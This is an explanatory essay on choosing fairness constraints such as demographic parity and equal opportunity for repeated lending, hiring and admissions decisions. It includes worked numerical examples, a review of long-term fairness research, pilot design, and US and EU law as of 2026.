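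A lender can also allow for error in its assumption about how people will respond to its rule. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) choose the rule with the best worst-case performance across responses close to the assumed one. This helps with the second row of the table, but it would help with the third only if the lender already suspected that the effect might be the opposite of what it assumed.

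*Simulating Eutopia* shows how sensitive the results can be to the strength of people's responses. Its more successful learner calculated those responses with a simplified version of the simulator's own equations, an advantage no real lender has. Even so, when the study doubled the strength of the responses, the average wealth gap under the adjustable equal wealth goal rose from $252,000 to about $1.2 million, though the gap stayed small in some runs. The $252,000 figure is higher than the one in the table because it averages the size of the gap in each run, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

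Monitoring would catch some of these errors. In the last row of the table, group B's qualification rate would start falling immediately, and a lender that measured it could change its policy. But the lender would have to estimate how many rejected applicants were qualified, since it wouldn't see their outcomes, and missing outcomes of this kind caused some of the algorithms in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* to fail.

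Anyone who expects demographic parity to narrow the gap in qualifications is assuming that acceptance helps people, so even this simple rule relies on a model. Its advantage is that a regulator can easily check compliance without knowing how people respond to decisions. A lender that misses a ten-year outcome target, by contrast, can blame the economy. It could even justify rejecting more applicants from group B today by claiming that rejection will motivate them, and nobody could disprove this for years.

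A long-run goal can also be used alongside the simple rule. Weber and colleagues describe how to combine ELF with constraints such as demographic parity, so that a new model must satisfy both. They haven't tested the combination, and requiring both would probably make ELF return "No Solution Found" more often.

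## How to choose a fairness criterion for a decision that repeats

Because the same constraint can help one population and harm another, anyone choosing one has to find out which kind of population they are dealing with. Five questions narrow the choice, and the order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary:

1. What should the constraint achieve?
2. What do acceptance and rejection do to the people whose decisions would change?
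3. Do the groups respond differently, or do scores mean different things in each?
4. Which group's acceptance rate would move?
5. Who would stop applying?

Different goals can point to different constraints. Schwöbel and Remmers discuss a 2013 report for the European Commission on company boards, which set three goals: helping women compete for jobs, reducing the harm to careers from unequal family duties, and improving gender balance in the bodies that hold power. Demographic parity directly matches the last goal. It doesn't address family duties, and whether it helps women compete depends on what happens afterwards. A regulator who wants equal access for its own sake can choose demographic parity straight away and use the other questions to estimate its drawbacks. One who wants equal chances for qualified people can choose equal opportunity. For a regulator who cares about the long-run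 gap or group B's level, the choice depends on the remaining questions.

A constraint changes decisions only for people between the old threshold and the new one, so the average effect of a loan on all borrowers can be misleading. These people's outcomes if accepted should be compared with their outcomes if rejected, not with their earlier scores. If a recession would lower their scores by 20 points if they were rejected and by 10 if they were accepted, acceptance helps them even though their scores fall. If acceptance weakens people's motivation, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining a fairness constraint with support that helps accepted people become or stay qualified.

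A lender can check what scores mean by comparing the earlier scores of people in each group who repaid a loan. If those in group B had lower scores, the score probably underrates the group, and better information about applicants may help more than a constraint. To check how people respond to decisions, the lender needs to follow equally qualified people from each group who received the same decision. If a smaller share of those in group B are qualified the next time, equal acceptance rates alone won't remove the gap.

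To see which groups' acceptance rates would change, the lender can calculate its most profitable thresholds under each constraint, using data on current applicants. A regulator could ask for this calculation before imposing a constraint, and again whenever the mix of applicants changes. In an earlier example, equal opportunity led a bank to accept 93% of group B when the group made up 10% of applicants, but only 50% when it made up 15%.

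Acceptance rates also don't show how many people have stopped applying. If a lender accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants from group B one year and 250 of 500 the next, the rate rises from 40% to 50%, but 150 fewer people get loans.

### Likely effects in ten cases

In the table, P marks a result proved under the conditions given in earlier sections, S marks a simulated result, and G marks a guess.

| Case | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Source |
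|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps both groups; equally qualified people score alike | Gap lasts (S) | Gap no larger (P), usually the smallest of the three (S) | Gap no larger (P) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Acceptance weakens motivation in both groups; equally qualified people score alike | Gap lasts (S) | Gap no smaller (P), usually the largest of the three (S) | Gap no smaller (P) | Zhang and colleagues |
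| Acceptance helps; groups respond alike; only unqualified people score lower in B | B stays behind (P) | Gap narrows or B overtakes A (P) | Gap narrows, B not ahead (P) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Acceptance helps; groups respond alike; qualified people also score lower in B | B stays behind (S) | Roughly equal (S) | Equal, or a wider gap if good borrowers suffer from rejection (S) | Zhang and colleagues |
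| Groups would become equal anyway, but equally qualified people score differently | Equal (by assumption) | Unequal (P) | Unequal (P) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Repaying raises scores and defaulting lowers them; one round | B's mean doesn't fall (P) | B's mean can rise or fall (P) | B's mean can rise or fall (P) | Liu and colleagues |
| The same, over many rounds | Misses some helpful loans (G) | Highest risk of too many loans (G) | Lower risk, but may reduce lending to B (G) | None |
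| Institution sees who is qualified; people respond to their group's treatment | Equal or unequal, depending on the start (P) | Equal at B's level if it accepts fewer of A; uncertain if it accepts more of B (P) | Same as no constraint (P) | Mouzannar and colleagues |
| People decide whether to acquire a skill before they apply | Unequal standards can last (P) | Gap closes, or B invests less (P) | Depends on how many unqualified people get in (G) | Coate and Loury |
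| People stop applying after rejections they consider unfair | B leaves faster (S) | Difference in leaving narrows (S) | Difference in leaving narrows (S) | Dankloff and colleagues |

A real decision can fit several rows of the table at once. Lending may involve scores that underrate group B, loans that harm people who default, and applicants who give up, and no theorem in the table covers all three together. The table is therefore more useful for ruling out confident claims than for forecasting. For example, a lender that knows acceptance weakens motivation shouldn't expect demographic parity to narrow the gap.

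### A lender that doesn't know what rejection does

We return to the bank from the one-round examples, with group B making up 15% of applicants. The bank breaks even at ρ = 0.8. Of every 100 applicants in group A, 90 have ρ = 0.9 and 10 have ρ = 0.4. Of every 100 in group B, 30 have ρ = 0.9, 20 have ρ = 0.75 and 50 have ρ = 0.4. The bank knows that repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. It doesn't know r, the number of points a rejection removes. If rejected people respond by paying off debts, r could be negative.

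On average, accepting someone leaves them with a higher score than rejecting them if

225ρ − 150 + r > 0, or ρ > (150 − r)/225.

If a rejection lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, the success probability above which people benefit from a loan drops from 0.67 to 0.44. If a rejection raises the score by 30 points, that threshold rises to 0.8. The bank can't tell which applicants a loan would help until it knows r, the score change from a rejection.

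Suppose the aim is to raise group B's mean score. Without a constraint, the bank would accept 30% of group B, and the group's mean would change by 15.75 − 0.7r points. Under equal opportunity, it would accept 50%, and the mean would change by 19.5 − 0.5r points. Under demographic parity, it would accept 90%, and the mean would change by −4.5 − 0.1r points.

| Effect of a rejection on the score | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
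|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | +36.75 | +34.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | +15.75 | +19.5 | −4.5 |
| −50 | −19.25 | −5.5 | −9.5 |
| −80 | −40.25 | −20.5 | −12.5 |

Equal opportunity is the best of the three for group B unless a rejection adds more than about 19 points or removes more than 60. It is also the safest choice for group B if the bank knows only that this effect lies somewhere in the table's range. At worst, it leaves the group's mean 8 points below what the best option would give, compared with 28 points for no constraint and 38 for demographic parity.

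But anyone who cares about both groups would object to this choice. To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank cuts lending to group A from 90% of applicants to 64%, because that costs less than lending to people in group B with ρ = 0.4. If rejection has no effect, group A's average gain falls from 47 points to 34, while group B's rises by less than 4.

The bank could instead lower its threshold to ρ = 0.75 for everyone. This gives group B the same 50% acceptance rate and leaves group A's at 90%. It costs the bank 0.75 units of profit per 100 applicants, compared with about 12 under equal opportunity and 13 under demographic parity. The policy violates both constraints, but it is better for the two groups combined than either constraint unless rejection does a great deal of harm. In a real population, some people in group A would also have success probabilities between 0.75 and 0.8, so the lower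 threshold would cost the bank more, but those people would benefit too.

### What a pilot would have to measure

To decide on the lower threshold, the bank needs to learn how lending affects the scores of people with ρ = 0.75. It could take 1,600 such applicants, accept a random half and follow everyone's scores. If individual score changes have a standard deviation of about 100 points, the difference in average change between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If rejection has no effect on scores, the expected difference is 19 points in favour of lending, which a pilot of this size would probably detect. A pilot with 400 people would have a margin of 20 points and could easily miss it. The 800 loans in the larger pilot would cost the bank about 200 units.

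Testing demographic parity would also require lending to people with ρ = 0.4. The effect there is likely to be larger, so 100 loans might be enough to measure it, but about 60 of them would end in default. A bank that doesn't intend to lend to these people after the test has no good reason to expose them to that risk.

The scores alone would not show whether people had become more likely to repay. The pilot should also record payments on all of their debts and whether rejected people apply again. It should run longer than 18 months, because the St. Louis credit-builder trial found differences between types of borrowers after a year that it could no longer detect after 18 months. The pilot would need about four times as many people to measure, with the same precision, whether the two groups respond differently.

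A pilot that accepts a few hundred applicants at random can't measure how people behave when they expect a new rule, because it doesn't change what school pupils or future applicants believe about their chances. To measure that behavior, an institution would have to announce different rules in different places and compare who prepares and who applies.

### How long to keep a constraint

A temporary constraint can be enough if it changes the conditions that created the gap. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models a job market with two stages. Firms must accept the same share of each group into entry-level jobs, but can later hire whomever they like for permanent jobs.

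Before applying, workers decide how much to invest in their education. Education costs less for people whose group has a good reputation, meaning that a large share of its members do well at work. A group's reputation can affect these costs through the resources and contacts available to its next generation. Group B's costs are higher at first, so firms under the constraint require less investment from its applicants. The people they accept from both groups are then equally able. As more of group B's members succeed at work, its reputation improves, education becomes cheaper for its younger members, and firms can require more investment from its applicants.

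Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to the same level. By then, firms would accept both groups at equal rates anyway, so the constraint no longer affects their decisions. They also prove that the final state is better for group B, and no worse for group A, than the unequal outcomes that can occur without the constraint. This second result requires that employers still want more skilled workers at the highest wage. If they don't, some people in group A may lose places.

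In the model, ability has the same distribution in both groups and only reputation makes their education costs differ, so no difference between the groups remains once their reputations are equal. Firms can see how much each applicant has invested, so people in group B still have to invest enough to meet a standard, even if it is lower. In Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium, by contrast, employers accept many people who failed the test, which gives the group less reason to invest.

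Lifting the constraint too early could undo the group's progress. Suppose a group's reputation depends on its average success rate over the past 20 years, and a constraint immediately raises its success rate from 40% to 60%. After five years, the average is only 45%. Calculating whether acceptance rates would still differ without the constraint is a better test than a fixed date.

Even then, a gap may return. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies two equally large groups that start out identical and face the same rules. A college has places for a fixed share of the population and accepts qualified people first. It treats equally qualified people from both groups the same, so it satisfies equal opportunity in every round. Everyone it accepts has the same chance, p, of being qualified in the next generation, while rejected people have a much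 lower chance.

By luck, one group sometimes has more successes than the other. It then gets more places, which help it keep its lead for a while. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the expected gap eventually disappears, but new gaps keep arising by chance. If α here stands for the share of the population with a college place, their equations imply that, near equilibrium, each generation's gap is on average

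p(1 − α)/(1 − αp)

times the previous one. With places for 30% of people and p = 0.9, half of a gap disappears in about five generations. With p = 0.98, it takes about 24. The more reliably college helps people, the longer an accidental lead lasts.

Chance matters most when groups are small and places are scarce. With places for 10% of people and 100 people in each group, the largest gap between groups over 100 generations averaged about half the gap that would exist if one group held all the places. In very large groups, such gaps almost vanish, so the result is more relevant to promotions in a small firm or a fellowship with a few winners than to national university admissions.

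A gap that starts by luck can become permanent if the leading group also gets a small extra advantage, for example because its successful members help others find jobs. With places for 30% of people and p = 0.9, raising the chances of the leading group's rejected members by 3 percentage points is enough to make the gap permanent. If their chances rise by 15 points, the other group ends up with no qualified members.

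The two models predict different outcomes after equality because they are built on different assumptions about small leads. If leads fade, an institution can lift the constraint and tolerate occasional gaps, but if leads grow, it needs to be ready to reimpose it. The institution could agree on a rule for reimposing the constraint, then phase it out and keep measuring qualification rates. The rule has to allow for chance differences between the groups. If people's qualifications are independent and 27% of each group is qualified on average, the difference in qualification rates has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for two groups of 100 and about 0.6 points for two groups of 10,000.

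A permanent cycle of this kind is hard to reconcile with the idea that special measures should end. As Schwöbel and Remmers note, the United Nations convention on discrimination against women requires states to end such measures once they have achieved equality of opportunity and treatment. But monitoring can continue after a measure ends.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the law limits how a lender can set thresholds to satisfy a constraint from the table. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the detailed rules under this law, and the latest version took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistical credit-scoring system to use age within limits, but no other protected characteristic. A lender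 therefore can't set separate thresholds for Black and white applicants or for women and men.

The new rule also ends the CFPB's recognition of disparate impact in lending. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Lenders still may not use a neutral feature as a proxy for race or sex to intentionally favour or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that chose features specifically to raise group B's acceptance rate could therefore face legal risk.

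For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes. The CFPB applies this ban to any programme that a for-profit lender offers or takes part in, so only programmes run entirely by non-profit organisations may still be freer to use these characteristics. For-profit lenders can design products for people with little credit history, whatever group they belong to. The lender's written plan for such a programme must give either an end date or a date for reviewing whether the programme is still needed.

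The courts may change these rules. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Civil rights and community groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

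Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows them and the CFPB's rule doesn't change that law. But federal agencies are withdrawing from such cases. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

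Employers also face legal limits on both unequal outcomes and unequal thresholds. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. A 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible, but an executive order can't repeal a statute. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. An employer whose test excludes many people from group B can therefore change the test or lower the threshold for everyone, but can't lower it only for group B.

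These limits strengthen the case for the common threshold in the lending example. It was the cheapest policy that helped group B, and a US lender could probably defend it by showing that it helps everyone near the threshold. Zhang and colleagues say that their qualitative conclusions also hold when both groups share a policy, although such a policy usually satisfies a fairness constraint only approximately.

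European law leaves more room for preferences in employment. Schwöbel and Remmers cite Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows member states to give specific advantages to the underrepresented sex in working life. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used for recruitment, college admissions and personal credit scoring. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also deal with the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its future inputs. The Act doesn't prescribe demographic parity, equal opportunity or any other formula. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

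### Judging by results or by equal treatment

So far, the choice has depended on a constraint's future effects. Some people reject that approach because they believe applicants are owed equal treatment now, whatever happens later.

Schwöbel and Remmers favor judging a fairness criterion by its results. They describe work by Hoda Heidari and Jon Kleinberg in which a policymaker gives preference to disadvantaged people only when considering later generations as well as the present one, because successful parents tend to have successful children.

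Schwöbel and Remmers discuss the main objections to board quotas. A company may appoint a woman over a better-qualified man, which violates equal treatment. Colleagues may assume that women owe their jobs to the quota. If some of those women then do badly, employers may think less of women in general. Schwöbel and Remmers reply that the last objection assumes there are hardly any qualified women to appoint. In 2019, 46% of women aged 30 to 34 in the EU had a degree or similar qualification, compared with 35% of men.

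That reply is weaker than it looks, since few people in their early thirties sit on the board of a large company and a degree is only part of what the job requires. It also doesn't answer the man who was passed over, because he objects to how the company treated him, and a better balance in ten years won't change that. Many Europeans seem to see merit in both sides. In a 2010 survey that Schwöbel and Remmers cite, 77% wanted more women in management, but only 19% favoured legal quotas.

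Equal treatment can also be an argument for a constraint. A person in group B may say that a lender owes the group equal access today and has no right to withhold it because of a forecast. People have good reason to distrust such forecasts. In the 1980s, an American battery maker barred women who could have children from jobs that exposed them to lead, citing the danger to a future pregnancy. The danger was real, but the policy also kept women out of well-paid work, and the Supreme Court ruled it illegal discrimination in 1991.

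A lender is similarly tempted to describe a profitable refusal as protection. The bank in the worked example can't honestly claim it is protecting people with a 75% chance of repaying unless a rejection would leave them better off than a loan would.

A commitment to equal treatment doesn't tell a lender which constraint to choose. A lender can treat groups equally by applying the same threshold to each, accepting the same share of each, or giving qualified people in each the same chance, but it usually can't do all three. Schwöbel and Remmers, drawing on work by Reuben Binns, argue that such conflicts often come from unstated moral and factual assumptions. Someone who thinks group B's lower scores result from past injustice may see a common threshold as unequal treatment, while someone who doesn't may see it as the only fair rule.

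Judging a criterion only by its results can seem unfair to individuals. In the earlier example, a lender could make two groups equally qualified by accepting 50% of group A and 25% of group B, because acceptance weakened people's motivation. An applicant from group B could reasonably ask why she should be refused a loan to improve her group's average.

A reasonable compromise is to choose between policies by their results, but to demand much stronger evidence before turning people away on the grounds that a loan would harm them. The evidence should compare how people like those the lender would reject fare when accepted and when rejected. If it shows a real risk, the lender can often explain that risk and let the applicant decide. The lender can still refuse a loan it expects to lose money on, as long as it gives that as the reason.
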